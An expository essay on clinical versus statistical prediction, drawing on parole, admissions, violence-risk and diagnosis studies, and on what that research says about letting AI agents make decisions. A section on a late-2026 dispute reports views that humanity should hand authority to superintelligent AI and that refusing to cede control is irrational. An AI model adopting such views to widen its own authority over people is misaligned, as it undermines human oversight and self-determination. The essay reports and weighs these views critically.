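# Mechanical Rules, Expert Judgment and Which Decisions AI Agents Should Make

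## The question and the distinctions it rests on

To forecast how a case will turn out, an expert can study the facts and form an opinion, or a clerk can put the same facts through a formula. Psychologists call the comparison of these two methods "clinical versus statistical prediction". Researchers have compared them since the 1920s in parole, medicine, university admissions, lending and other fields, and the formulas have usually done as well as the experts or better. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the subject its standard form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

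The old comparison now also applies to AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. An agent is built around a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out instructions in ordinary language. Some people want agents to make decisions that experts have made until now. Others hold that ambiguous, high-stakes decisions need a human with a body, experience and something to lose. Whether the research on formulas helps either side depends on a few distinctions, most of which come up in a single parole case.

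### One parole decision, three deciders

Parole is the release of a prisoner, under supervision, before the full sentence is over. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how Pennsylvania handled it in the late 1970s. The state considered prisoners with maximum terms of two years or more once they had served half of the maximum. Prison staff wrote a summary recommendation, and a case analyst added a report. An interviewer with access to both then met the prisoner and made a final recommendation to the parole board. The interviewer also rated the prisoner, on four- or five-point scales, for factors such as risk of future crime and "assaultive potential". The 1,035 interviews between October 1977 and May 1978 led to 743 final decisions by the board, which granted parole in 84.7% of them.

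A points score can do the same job without anyone meeting the prisoner. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois parole board, assembled 21 factors, including age, type of offense and whether the person had held a job. Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Burgess scored each factor 0 or 1, added up the scores, and predicted success for anyone with at least ten points in their favor. A parole authority that released everyone with ten points or more could have a clerk make the decisions instead of a board.

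Suppose the authority gives the file to an AI agent. The agent reads the staff summary, the analyst's report and a transcript of the interview. It notices that a court record is missing and requests it, checks the prisoner's account against the disciplinary log, and writes a recommendation with reasons. With the right permissions, it could also issue the release order and book the first appointment with a parole officer.

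An authority that uses all three still has to choose which to follow when they disagree. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give the example of an applicant to dental school. If an equation predicts that the applicant will do well and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. Each method can help improve the other over time, but the school has to follow one of them when it makes this decision. Grove and Meehl add that in most settings experts and formulas disagree in a sizable share of cases.

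### Gathering facts and combining them

People often hear "expert versus formula" as "interview versus test score". Meehl insisted that these are separate matters. Gathering data means obtaining the facts of a case, by interview, test, observation or search of the records. Combining data means turning those facts into a prediction. Clinical combination happens in someone's head, by an informal process that nobody has written down, and in this literature the word "clinical" covers every profession, parole boards and loan officers included. Mechanical combination follows a fully specified procedure that always gives the same output for the same input. Meehl's question concerned only the combining, and either kind of data can go with either way of combining it:

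| | Combined in the head | Combined mechanically |
|---|---|---|
| **Interview impressions** | The interviewer finds the prisoner remorseful but evasive and concludes that he will probably reoffend. | The interviewer rates remorse and evasiveness from 1 to 5, and a clerk enters the ratings in a formula. |
| **Test scores and records** | A board member reads the test scores and the list of convictions and forms an overall view. | A clerk enters the test scores and the number of convictions in a formula. |

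Grove and Meehl describe studies that fit the two less familiar corners of this table. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve after electroshock therapy. Some items were very impressionistic, such as a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense, but the scale combined them by fixed numerical weights. In the opposite corner is a 1943 study by Sarbin, in which college counselors had each student's aptitude score and school grades, as well as interview notes and other information, and used their own judgment to predict the student's college grades.

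A formula can be better than an expert at combining observations without replacing the expert who makes them. Someone still has to notice that the prisoner is evasive before a formula can weigh that. An interviewer may also be very perceptive and still weigh the observations badly. Dawes and colleagues cite a study of Hodgkin's disease, by Einhorn, in which the same pathologists did both jobs. They rated biopsy slides on nine features and also gave each slide an overall rating for severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, while a formula that combined their nine ratings had a modest one, so the pathologists had seen something useful that their overall ratings didn't capture.

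The line between the two steps is not perfectly sharp, as Dawes and colleagues concede. If an interviewer writes down "overall, a bad risk" and a clerk enters that in a formula as one of ten items, it is hard to say whether the item is a fact or a finished judgment. Language models make the line matter more because they can do either step. Recht points out that such models can now process detailed health records, which widens the range of facts a formula can use. A parole authority could have a language model score an interview transcript for evasiveness and leave the combining to a formula. Or it could let an agent do everything from reading the transcript to making the decision. Both arrangements would be called AI, but the prediction still comes from the procedure that Meehl's studies tested only in the first.

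### Rules, models and agents

A fixed rule is a written procedure, such as a threshold, a checklist or a points score, that decides without discretion. Recht gives the example of a tax credit with hard limits on income and expenses. Lawmakers choose the limits and don't need to estimate them from what happened to earlier claimants. A statistical model is also mechanical, but its weights come from past cases with known outcomes. In the Pennsylvania study, researchers related three facts about each parolee (type of offense, number of convictions, and rule violations in the last year in prison) to the parolee's behavior in the year after release. Burgess's score falls between the two. According to Grove and Meehl, he relied on expert opinion to say which factors were favorable and did not try to find the best weights, though he did check the totals against thousands of actual outcomes.

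An AI agent differs from both in ways that bear on the evidence. Its developers did not fit it to data on past parolees and their outcomes, so it has no short list of parole weights that a lawyer or statistician could inspect. It may choose which documents to open. It may also give different recommendations if it is run twice on the same file, or if the file's paragraphs are reordered. Grove and Meehl, in their survey of the research, defined mechanical procedures broadly enough to include some early artificial intelligence programs. But they required predictions to be precisely reproducible, so an agent whose answer varies from run to run would not have qualified.

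The word "AI" obscures this difference. Recht remarks that people now use it for the statistical methods they called machine learning a decade ago. The word therefore covers both a three-variable formula that a clerk could work out on paper and a system that can write to a court and issue an order.

### Predictions, decisions and actions

A prediction is a statement about what will happen, such as "this prisoner, if released, has a 15% chance of failing on parole within a year". It needs a criterion, which is a recorded outcome that someone can score it against. The Pennsylvania parole board counted anything from a technical violation of the parole conditions to a new crime as a failure, and about a quarter of parolees failed in the first year. A decision is a choice among options, such as whether to release or hold the prisoner. An action is what someone does to carry out the decision, such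 as signing the order.

Getting from a prediction to a decision takes a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let $p$ be the probability that the prisoner fails if released, $L_r$ the harm of releasing someone who fails, and $L_h$ the harm of holding someone who would have succeeded. Releasing the prisoner has the lower expected harm when

$$p\,L_r < (1-p)\,L_h, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{L_h}{L_r + L_h}.$$

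A board that thinks a failed release is four times as bad as a needless year in prison will release anyone whose risk $p$ is below 20%, while a board that thinks it nine times as bad will set the threshold at 10%. If both predict a 15% risk for the same prisoner, the first will release him and the second will not, even though neither has made a prediction error. A better estimate of $p$ would help both boards, but no estimate can settle whether four or nine is the right number. A points score with a cut-off also implies such a number, which whoever set the cut-off chose, perhaps without noticing.

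The economics paper *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that psychologists' comparisons of doctors' risk assessments with those of statistical predictors do not by themselves show that patients would do better if doctors had to follow treatment guidelines instead of using their own judgment. The point is sound and also applies to parole, but it has limits. Grove and Meehl were answering clinicians who said that their job was to change behavior and not merely to predict it. They replied that anyone who picks a treatment expects it to make a good outcome more likely. Doing nothing is also an option that rests on a forecast. So although a decision always needs more than a prediction, poor predictions will usually lead to poor decisions.

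Whoever has the formal power to make a decision may not be the one who effectively makes it. In Pennsylvania, the law gave parole decisions to the board, and interviewers only made recommendations. But the board did what the interviewer had recommended in all but one of the 743 cases, so *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*, a study of that board, treats the interviewer as the key decision maker. The board may still have used its own judgment, since some interviewers were themselves board members and others may have learned what the board would accept. An AI agent in the interviewer's role would also have no formal power. The usual measure of an agent's freedom is its autonomy, the range of actions it may take without a person approving each one. This agent would formally have almost no autonomy, but in practice its recommendation could settle nearly every case.

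### The two positions

The case for handing decisions to machines starts from Grove and Meehl's count of 136 studies, in which mechanical combination almost always equaled or beat clinical combination. When the two methods disagree, a parole board has to choose one. On this view, if it sticks with the less accurate method, even to keep a person in charge, it will release more people who go on to do harm, or hold more people who would have done none, than it had to. A board member's feeling of certainty about a particular prisoner is no reason to set the formula aside until researchers have counted how often such feelings turn out to be right.

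The case for keeping people in charge starts with the hardest decisions, where information is incomplete, the evidence conflicts and a mistake may be irreversible. Its defenders say these decisions need embodied judgment, which depends on the perception, skill and concern that come from living and acting in a body among other people. In *When machines judge without knowing*, an opinion article about cybersecurity, Patel and Weinbaum call human judgment "embodied and contextual" and stress that a person can doubt a first impression, pause, and decide not to act. They argue that accountability should stay with people because a language model can express confidence without comprehension. They don't test this argument, which combines two claims that need different support. One is that people judge better in such cases, which could in principle be measured. The other is that a person ought to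 answer for the outcome, which could be true even where the machine judges better.

The case for machines uses "machine" to cover both formulas and AI agents. The studies tested formulas, so at most they directly support handing a decision to a formula. Extending that conclusion to AI agents requires a further premise, either that agents share whatever made the formulas successful or that they have a good record of their own on decisions of the same kind. The objection that machines lack understanding doesn't by itself show that they will predict badly. Burgess's formula was a sum of 21 zeros and ones, which understands nothing, and it still held up well against prison psychiatrists.

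### The dispute in November 2026

Leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly over a version of this question in late November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. Mills attributed this claim to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said publicly in February that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The argument Mills attributes to this camp repeats the case for machines with newer evidence. According to this argument, people should drive far less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human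 drivers, and refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI prevents disasters better than any person can. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had objected to any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had defended people's agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his complaint that the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. He rejects the former, and said that society should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. His view on tasks is mixed. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) lists his examples of driving a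 car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, where he thinks more freedom for AI is in many cases clearly desirable and will save lives. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while changing nothing in their products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

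All of these people sell competing products, and none of them offered evidence about who decides better. They also disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Amodei had said before that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, so he accepts that accuracy is not the only consideration. His distinction works well for a cancer drug, where the task ends in a molecule that others can test. It works less well for parole, because an agent that completed the whole task, from opening the file to issuing the order, would be exercising the state's power to decide whether a person goes free.

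## What the comparison studies found

### Three early studies

The research began with parole. In 1928 Burgess published a test of his 21-factor score on 3,000 people whom Illinois had already paroled, 1,000 from each of three prisons. (Meehl's 1954 book gives the total as 1,000, an error that Grove and Meehl later corrected.) Three prison psychiatrists, who could see all 21 factors, also predicted who would succeed.

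Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the hit rates Meehl reported for two psychiatrists. Of the people they expected to succeed, 85% and 80% did, compared with 76% for Burgess's score. Of the people they expected to fail, only 30% and 51% did, compared with 69% for the score. The psychiatrists set aside an unknown number of cases as doubtful, while the score gave a prediction for everyone. Grove and Meehl conclude that even this crude tally was more accurate than clinical judgment.

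They are probably right, but the hit rates are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose that 25 of 100 parolees will fail. One forecaster predicts that 40 will fail and is right about 17 (43%), and 52 of the other 60 succeed (87%). A second forecaster predicts that only 10 will fail and is right about 6 (60%), and 71 of the other 90 succeed (79%). The two may be about equally good at telling risky parolees from safe ones, but the first is more willing to predict failure. That difference alone produces the pattern in Burgess's figures.

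In Sarbin's 1943 study, an equation and five counselors each predicted students' first-quarter grades before the grades were known. The 162 students had entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in the fall of 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and college aptitude score into the equation, whose weights came from an earlier group of students. The counselors, four of whom had doctorates, had the same two numbers, along with a preliminary interviewer's notes, an interest inventory, a personality inventory, further aptitude tests, and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies, siblings and whether the student had a quiet place to study. Each counselor also interviewed the students whose grades they predicted.

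Such studies usually measure success by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they line up perfectly. For the women, the correlation was .69 for the counselors and .70 for the equation. For the men, it was .35 for the counselors and .45 for the equation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in grades that the predictions account for, which among the men was about 12% for the counselors and 20% for the equation. Grove and Meehl call that difference significant, whereas Meehl's book had said that the two methods did not differ significantly. With only 73 men in the sample, the book's conclusion looks safer. Either way, the counselors had an interview and extra paperwork but showed no visible advantage over an equation that used only two numbers.

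Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy has by far the largest gap of the three. Psychiatric staff predicted each patient's outcome at a conference before treatment, and the 30-item scale gave a competing prediction. The therapy staff then judged the results on five steps. Grove and Meehl took these percentages of correct predictions from a graph in the original:

| Actual outcome | Psychiatrists correct | Scale correct | Patients |
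|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |

Over all 343 patients, that works out to about 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl suspect that the psychiatrists' predictions influenced the staff's later judgment of the results, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were. Later research gives no reason to expect a gap this wide elsewhere.

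### Meehl's tally

By 1954 Meehl could find 16 to 20 studies comparing mechanical and clinical prediction, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the mechanical predictions were more accurate than the clinical ones or about as accurate. The exception was a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher, but its test statistics turned out to be inflated, so Grove and Meehl treat it as a tie.

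Many of the results were close. In 1936 Henry Chauncey, later president of the Educational Testing Service, compared an equation with three members of the Harvard freshman dean's office in predicting the grades of 100 new students. The equation used two numbers, and the staff had those numbers as well as letters of recommendation and the students' own statements. All four correlations between predicted and actual grades were in the .60s, and the equation came second. The difference was clearer in a study by Melton with 14 counselors and 543 students, where the equation's average error was significantly smaller than the counselors'. Three counselors did better than the equation, but none significantly. The counselors were graduate students, however, so the result may not hold for more experienced experts.

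Meehl shared that worry. In the passages Pollock excerpts, he complained that researchers had revealed too little about the clinicians' skill, giving the example of an "otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician". Only five of the studies reported how each clinician had done, so the rest couldn't show whether a few people reliably beat the formula. He also noted that some researchers had tested a formula on the same people they had used to set its weights, which overstates its accuracy. But about half of the formulas with several variables were at a disadvantage because someone had chosen their weights by judgment or another inefficient method.

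The studies also covered a narrow range of outcomes. All but one concerned success in school or training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Meehl wanted more research on which situations suited each method, and he thought Sarbin had generalized too strongly from the results so far.

### The 136 studies

Grove led the largest meta-analysis, or statistical pooling, of the studies that followed. He and Meehl previewed the results in 1996, and he published them in full with Zald, Lebow, Snitz and Nelson in 2000 as *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*. The paper included studies on health or human behavior, published in English since the 1920s, that reported the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical prediction.

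The reviewers left out studies in which the experts and the formula made predictions about different people, since one group might have been easier to predict. For the same reason, they left out comparisons in which only the experts could decline hard cases. They allowed one side to have more information than the other, but only if it also had all of the other side's information. The experts had extra information in most of the studies, and the formula never had more than the experts. If the extra information biased the comparison, it did so in the experts' favor.

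The 136 studies contained 617 separate comparisons. A study that tried dozens of formulas could have swamped the rest, so Grove and colleagues represented each study by the median of its differences. To put hit rates and correlations on a single scale, they used two standard transformations. For hit rates $p$ and correlations $r$, the difference between formula and expert was

$$d = \arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{formula}}} - \arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{expert}}} \quad \text{or} \quad d = \operatorname{artanh}\, r_{\text{formula}} - \operatorname{artanh}\, r_{\text{expert}}.$$

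They counted a study as a clear result for the formula if $d$ was at least 0.1, as a clear result for the expert if $d$ was −0.1 or lower, and as a tie otherwise. A hit rate of 60% against 50% just meets the cut-off, as does a correlation of .57 against .50. A clear result therefore required a lead of about 9 or 10 percentage points for hit rates in the middle of the range. Grove and Meehl concede that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

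In the full report, 63 studies clearly favored the formula, 65 were ties and 8 clearly favored the expert. (The 1996 preview has 64, 64 and 8.) If experts and formulas were equally good overall, the 71 clear results should have split roughly in half, and a split of 63 to 8 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

But experts matched or beat the formula in 73 of the same 136 studies, more than half. Grove and Meehl argued, about an earlier batch of studies, that a tie should go to the formula because it usually costs less. That is a reasonable tiebreaker, but it doesn't make the formula more accurate. Based on these studies, an institution that switched to a formula would have predicted noticeably better a little under half the time and seldom noticeably worse.

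Grove and Meehl had hoped to find an area in which experts do better than formulas, and were disappointed that the eight exceptions didn't cluster in any field or profession. In seven of the eight, the expert had more data than the formula. Grove and Meehl attributed the exceptions to that advantage combined with sampling error. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves open which of the extra facts helped the experts, if any did. The answer would be useful to anyone deciding when to rely on experts, who often do know more than the formula outside a study. The eight studies are too few and too scattered to tell.

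Interview data seems not to have helped the experts. Those who had it fell further behind the formula than those who did not. This is a comparison between studies that may have differed in other ways, such as the outcome or the quality of the formula, so it can't prove that interviews made anyone's predictions worse. It still counts against the view that an expert's advantage comes from meeting the person, and it fits what happened to Sarbin's counselors.

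Experience and professional training made little or no difference to how experts compared with the formula. The type of formula mattered somewhat, and the best results came from weighted sums with weights estimated from data. Grove and Meehl also checked formulas in which one fact changes the importance of another. Almost all of the apparent advantage of these formulas came from a single large study of a personality test. Without that study, their hit rate was only about two percentage points higher than that of simpler formulas.

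Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered 56 years of research in a second large meta-analysis. In the 48 effect sizes from their most stringent sample, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinical ones. The gap was smaller when clinicians knew how common the outcome was. The two meta-analyses share many studies, so the second is more a check on the first one's methods than new evidence. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, quote Ægisdóttir's group as calling the evidence "not overwhelming" and asking for "more temperance on both sides".

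### Hiring, admissions and violence

Pooling studies of shock therapy with studies of college grades can hide differences between fields, and later reviewers have mostly reviewed one field at a time. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples of job and college applicants from 17 studies. They matched the facts available to the experts and the formulas as closely as they could, so their result is close to a pure test of how people combine facts. They also excluded formulas whose makers had chosen the variables after seeing the outcomes, and estimated how much accuracy each fitted formula would lose on new applicants.

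Mechanical combination predicted job performance more than 50% better than people did, even when those people knew the job and the organization well. It also predicted college grades better. The 50% refers to the relative increase in correlation, so a rise from .20 to a little over .30 would be an improvement of that size. That is a large gain for an employer who hires hundreds of people, though most of the differences in performance between workers would still be unpredictable.

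Studies of predicting violence and reoffending are the most relevant to parole, but the older ones were weaker than commonly thought. Viljoen and colleagues re-examined 46 studies of unaided judgment that nine earlier reviews had relied on. Thirty dated from the 1980s or earlier. The reviewers rated 41 of the 46 (89%) at high risk of bias, and only 12 had compared unaided judgment directly with a risk assessment tool on the same people. In 19 studies, the researchers inferred the assessor's prediction from a legal decision instead of using an explicit one. They took a recommendation for release, for example, as a sign that the assessor thought the person low-risk. That inference is unreliable, because a board may release someone it considers fairly risky if it thinks needless detention does great harm.

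The conditions were also unequal, because the unaided judgments nearly always came from professionals at work, while researchers did all of the structured ratings. Five of the six meta-analyses in the group had found structured methods significantly better, but because of problems like these, the reviewers called for a new review restricted to direct comparisons.

Several of them then carried it out. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, registered their plan in advance and found 31 direct comparisons with 45,673 judgments of risk. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgment did. The result held after they allowed for risk of bias, and it did not depend on the population, the setting or how researchers measured the outcome. For a parole board,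 this is better evidence than the 136 studies because it covers the kind of prediction the board makes and meets the main objections to the earlier work.

One apparent exception is a widely discussed 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid. They gave short descriptions of real defendants to untrained people recruited online, who predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. But the participants learned after each of their 50 predictions whether it was right, which practicing clinicians rarely do. Viljoen and colleagues report that a new study by Lin and colleagues in 2020 found that the tools did significantly better than people who got no such feedback.

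### The dissent from medicine

The most careful review of medical diagnosis, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou's *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), had a different result. It covered studies in which doctors and a prediction rule had assessed the same patients, and a test or follow-up then established who had the disease. Such a rule turns symptoms, findings and test results into a probability of disease or a suggested next step. The rule had to be statistically derived, and the study had to test it on patients other than those used to develop it. The review included 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons. Doctors worked without the rule's result in 41 comparisons and with it in the other 5.

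The review uses two measures. One is the share of patients whom a method clears, meaning that it classifies them as free of the disease. Clearing more patients saves tests and treatment. The other is the share of cleared patients who have the disease after all, which should be as low as possible. In none of the 46 comparisons did a rule both clear more patients and miss a smaller share of disease among them. The counts that Sanders and colleagues give for the 41 comparisons with doctors working without the rule sort as follows:

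| Result on the two measures | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Rule better on one, similar on the other | 7 |
| Similar on both | 16 |
| Rule better on one, doctors better on the other | 4 |
| Doctors better on at least one, worse on neither | 14 |

This table doesn't support the claim that "formulas almost always equal or beat experts." It also doesn't show that doctors are better diagnosticians, because much of the result in the last row comes from where each side set its threshold. In a study of 8,138 emergency patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, doctors cleared 67%, and 3.0% of those had a clot. A rule called PERC cleared only 24%, and 1.3% of those had one. PERC's developers had set it to miss almost no clots, which meant more testing. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan.

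Changing a score's cut-off can change whether the score or the doctors appear to do better. A study of 607 patients tested the Wells score, the most common rule for lung clots, with two cut-offs. With the stricter one, the score cleared 54% of patients, and 4.0% of those had a clot. The doctors cleared 73%, and 6.3% of those had a clot. The score therefore missed fewer clots but cleared fewer patients. With the looser cut-off, the score cleared 74%, and 5.5% of those had a clot. It cleared about as many patients as the doctors and missed slightly fewer clots, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Sanders and colleagues think different thresholds probably explain most of the trade-offs they found. A pooled index of accuracy such as Grove's $d$ can't show such trade-offs.

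Thresholds don't explain every difference between doctors and scores. In a study of 405 outpatients with a suspected clot in a deep vein, doctors did better than the Wells score for that condition, although the two cleared nearly equal shares of patients (58% and 56%). Of the patients the doctors cleared, 19% had a clot, compared with 32% of those the score cleared. In another study, of 7,940 patients with suspected lung clots, the two methods performed almost equally. Doctors cleared 68% and missed 3.1%, and the score cleared 69% and missed 3.2%.

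Some features of these studies probably helped the doctors. In many of them, doctors recorded the patient's signs and symptoms on a form before giving an opinion, which may have made their judgment more accurate than it is on an ordinary shift. The review also required every rule to work on new patients, a stricter standard than many older formulas had to meet. The Wells score for lung clots includes the doctor's own opinion on whether another diagnosis is more likely, so the score is not fully independent of the judgment it was compared with.

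The studies have serious weaknesses. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Some of the bias would favor the rules, since researchers often worked out a rule's result afterward and may have known the diagnosis. Other flaws would favor the doctors. In one study of 647 adults with ankle injuries, doctors and the Ottawa ankle rules each caught 98% of the fractures, but the doctors judged X-rays unnecessary for 62% of the patients and the rules for only 24%. The doctors probably knew that every patient would be X-rayed anyway, so they risked nothing by saying an X-ray wasn't needed. In a French randomized trial, emergency doctors with real responsibility for their patients X-rayed 99.6% of them without the rules and 79% with the rules. What a doctor says in a study can therefore differ greatly from what the same doctor would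 do in practice.

That trial tested whether doctors with a rule do better than doctors without one, which is more useful for a hospital to know. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) covers 27 randomized trials of this kind. In five trials on sore throats, rules cut antibiotic prescriptions by about 14%. Rules had no clear effect on unnecessary operations for suspected appendicitis, and they didn't improve care for children with possible serious bacterial infections. Few trials measured whether patients ended up healthier.

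The medical dissent should change how people state the general result. For diagnosis by doctors who have examined the patient, the best current summary is that rules and doctors usually perform about equally well, with exceptions in both directions. Of the 136 studies in Grove, 65 were ties, so this contradicts Grove less than it seems to. The medical result does weaken the argument for choosing the formula when there is a tie. A doctor in an emergency department has to see the patient and collect the findings anyway, so the rule saves much less than an equation that replaces a committee. In violence prediction, the direct comparisons favor the tools, and a parole board has more reason than an emergency doctor to defer to a score.

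### What nobody sampled

To compare an expert with a formula, a researcher needs a question with a short list of possible answers, a formula that can answer it, and a record of what happened. The 136 studies cover subjects as varied as diagnoses, grades, parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms, but each reduces its subject to one prediction about one case. Grove's rules also excluded any study whose results could not be expressed as a hit rate, a correlation or something similar. The sample therefore consists of problems that suited a formula well enough for someone to build one. We can't tell from a count of these studies how often experts would match formulas on problems picked at random from a working week.

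The comparison studies don't cover open-ended tasks, such as writing a release plan for a prisoner. A parole officer who writes one has to think of the options before choosing among them, and there are indefinitely many possible plans. Researchers can check predictions of whether the prisoner will reoffend within two years against the record, but they have no record of how untried plans would have turned out.

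The studies also didn't test chains of action. In the Minnesota study, the clerk received two numbers for each student and the counselors received a file and an interview. Nobody had to decide which facts to find, or act on a first guess and then revise it. An AI agent that handles a parole file may have to do both. Each step changes what the agent sees next, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it, or a later step can catch it. A hit rate for single predictions doesn't measure how often either happens.

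Finally, the studies cover only outcomes that someone recorded. Courts record new convictions, and colleges record grades. Hardly anyone records whether a released prisoner became a better parent, or whether a patient who received bad news understood it. People who defend expert judgment often have such outcomes in mind. They may be right that experts handle them well, but the comparison studies contain no evidence either way.

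## Why simple formulas match or beat experts

Simple formulas can match better-informed experts partly because a formula always gives the same answer for the same file, while an expert who sees the file twice may give two different answers. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, attributed this inconsistency to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction. These are unrelated to the case, so the variation they cause makes predictions less accurate.

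### Noise and bias

A parole interviewer might read a file and put the risk of failure at 10%, then read the same file a month later and say 25%. This variation is called noise. If the board releases anyone below 20%, the prisoner's freedom depends on when the interviewer reads the file. Bias is error in a consistent direction. An interviewer who always gives too much weight to remorse is biased, even if they always give the same file the same rating.

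Averaging the ratings of several interviewers cancels much of their noise, because one person's bad day rarely coincides with another's. It doesn't cancel a bias they share. A formula has no noise at all, but it can be as biased as any interviewer, and if it overweights remorse it will do so in every case. (A language model that answers differently from run to run has noise too.)

### The lens model

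Psychologists separate these errors with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. An expert can't observe a future outcome and has to judge it through cues, such as convictions or test scores. A researcher finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the outcome, and a second weighted sum that best predicts the expert's judgments. The two sums are related to the expert's accuracy by the equation

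$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

- $r_a$ is achievement, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- $R_e$ is predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and the sum that best predicts them. It is low when luck matters a great deal. Dawes and colleagues give the example of which old friends a parolee happens to meet in the first days out of prison.
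- $R_s$ is consistency, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the sum that best reproduces them.
- $G$ is matching, the correlation between the two sums. It is high when the expert weights the cues roughly as the best formula would.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert picks up something real that the sums miss, such as a fact outside the file or a telling combination of cues.

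For example, an expert with $R_e = 0.70$, $R_s = 0.75$, $G = 0.90$ and $C = 0$ would have an achievement of $0.90 \times 0.70 \times 0.75 = 0.47$. The weighted sum that best reproduces this expert's judgments is perfectly consistent, so its achievement is $G R_e = 0.90 \times 0.70 = 0.63$. It is more accurate than the expert even though it uses the same weights, including any mistaken ones.

The model also loses whatever the expert knew that doesn't fit into a weighted sum. The expert does better only if that knowledge is worth more than the inconsistency costs:

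$$C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2} > G R_e (1 - R_s).$$

With these numbers, the right side is 0.158 and the product of the two square roots is 0.472, so $C$ must exceed about 0.33, which would take a lot of insight.

A low $R_s$ doesn't always mean noise. An expert who consistently uses a fact the researcher left out will also look inconsistent, because no sum of the listed cues can reproduce those judgments. $C$ indicates whether the unexplained part of the judgments is useful, but we can't tell from the equation how much of it is noise.

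### Replacing experts with models of themselves

A researcher can build a model of an expert using only the expert's past judgments and the cues behind them, without knowing how the cases turned out. If such models work, they would be useful where outcomes are rare or take years to appear.

Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using only a profile of 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had originally chosen this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered and that simply adding them up would work badly. The task should therefore have favored the clinicians, but these were the correlations with the actual diagnosis:

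| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | .28 |
| Model of the typical clinician | .31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | .35 |
| Most accurate clinician | .39 |
| Five scores added or subtracted with equal weight | .44 |
| Best-fitting weighted sum of all 11 scores | .46 |

Of Goldberg's 29 models, 25 did better than the clinician they imitated. Grove and Meehl write that all 29 did, but that happened in only one of the seven groups of patients. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the average gain over the clinicians fell only from .03 to .02.

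The lens model equation shows why the gain was only .03. For the typical clinician, $G$ was .68, $R_e$ was .46, $R_s$ was .77 and $C$ was .08. Perfect consistency would add about .07, but leaving out the clinician's unmodeled insight would lose nearly .05. Averaging the judgments of all 29 clinicians helped more than modeling a typical one, but it requires 29 people to judge every case. A model of that average did slightly worse than the average (.33), since averaging had already removed most of the noise.

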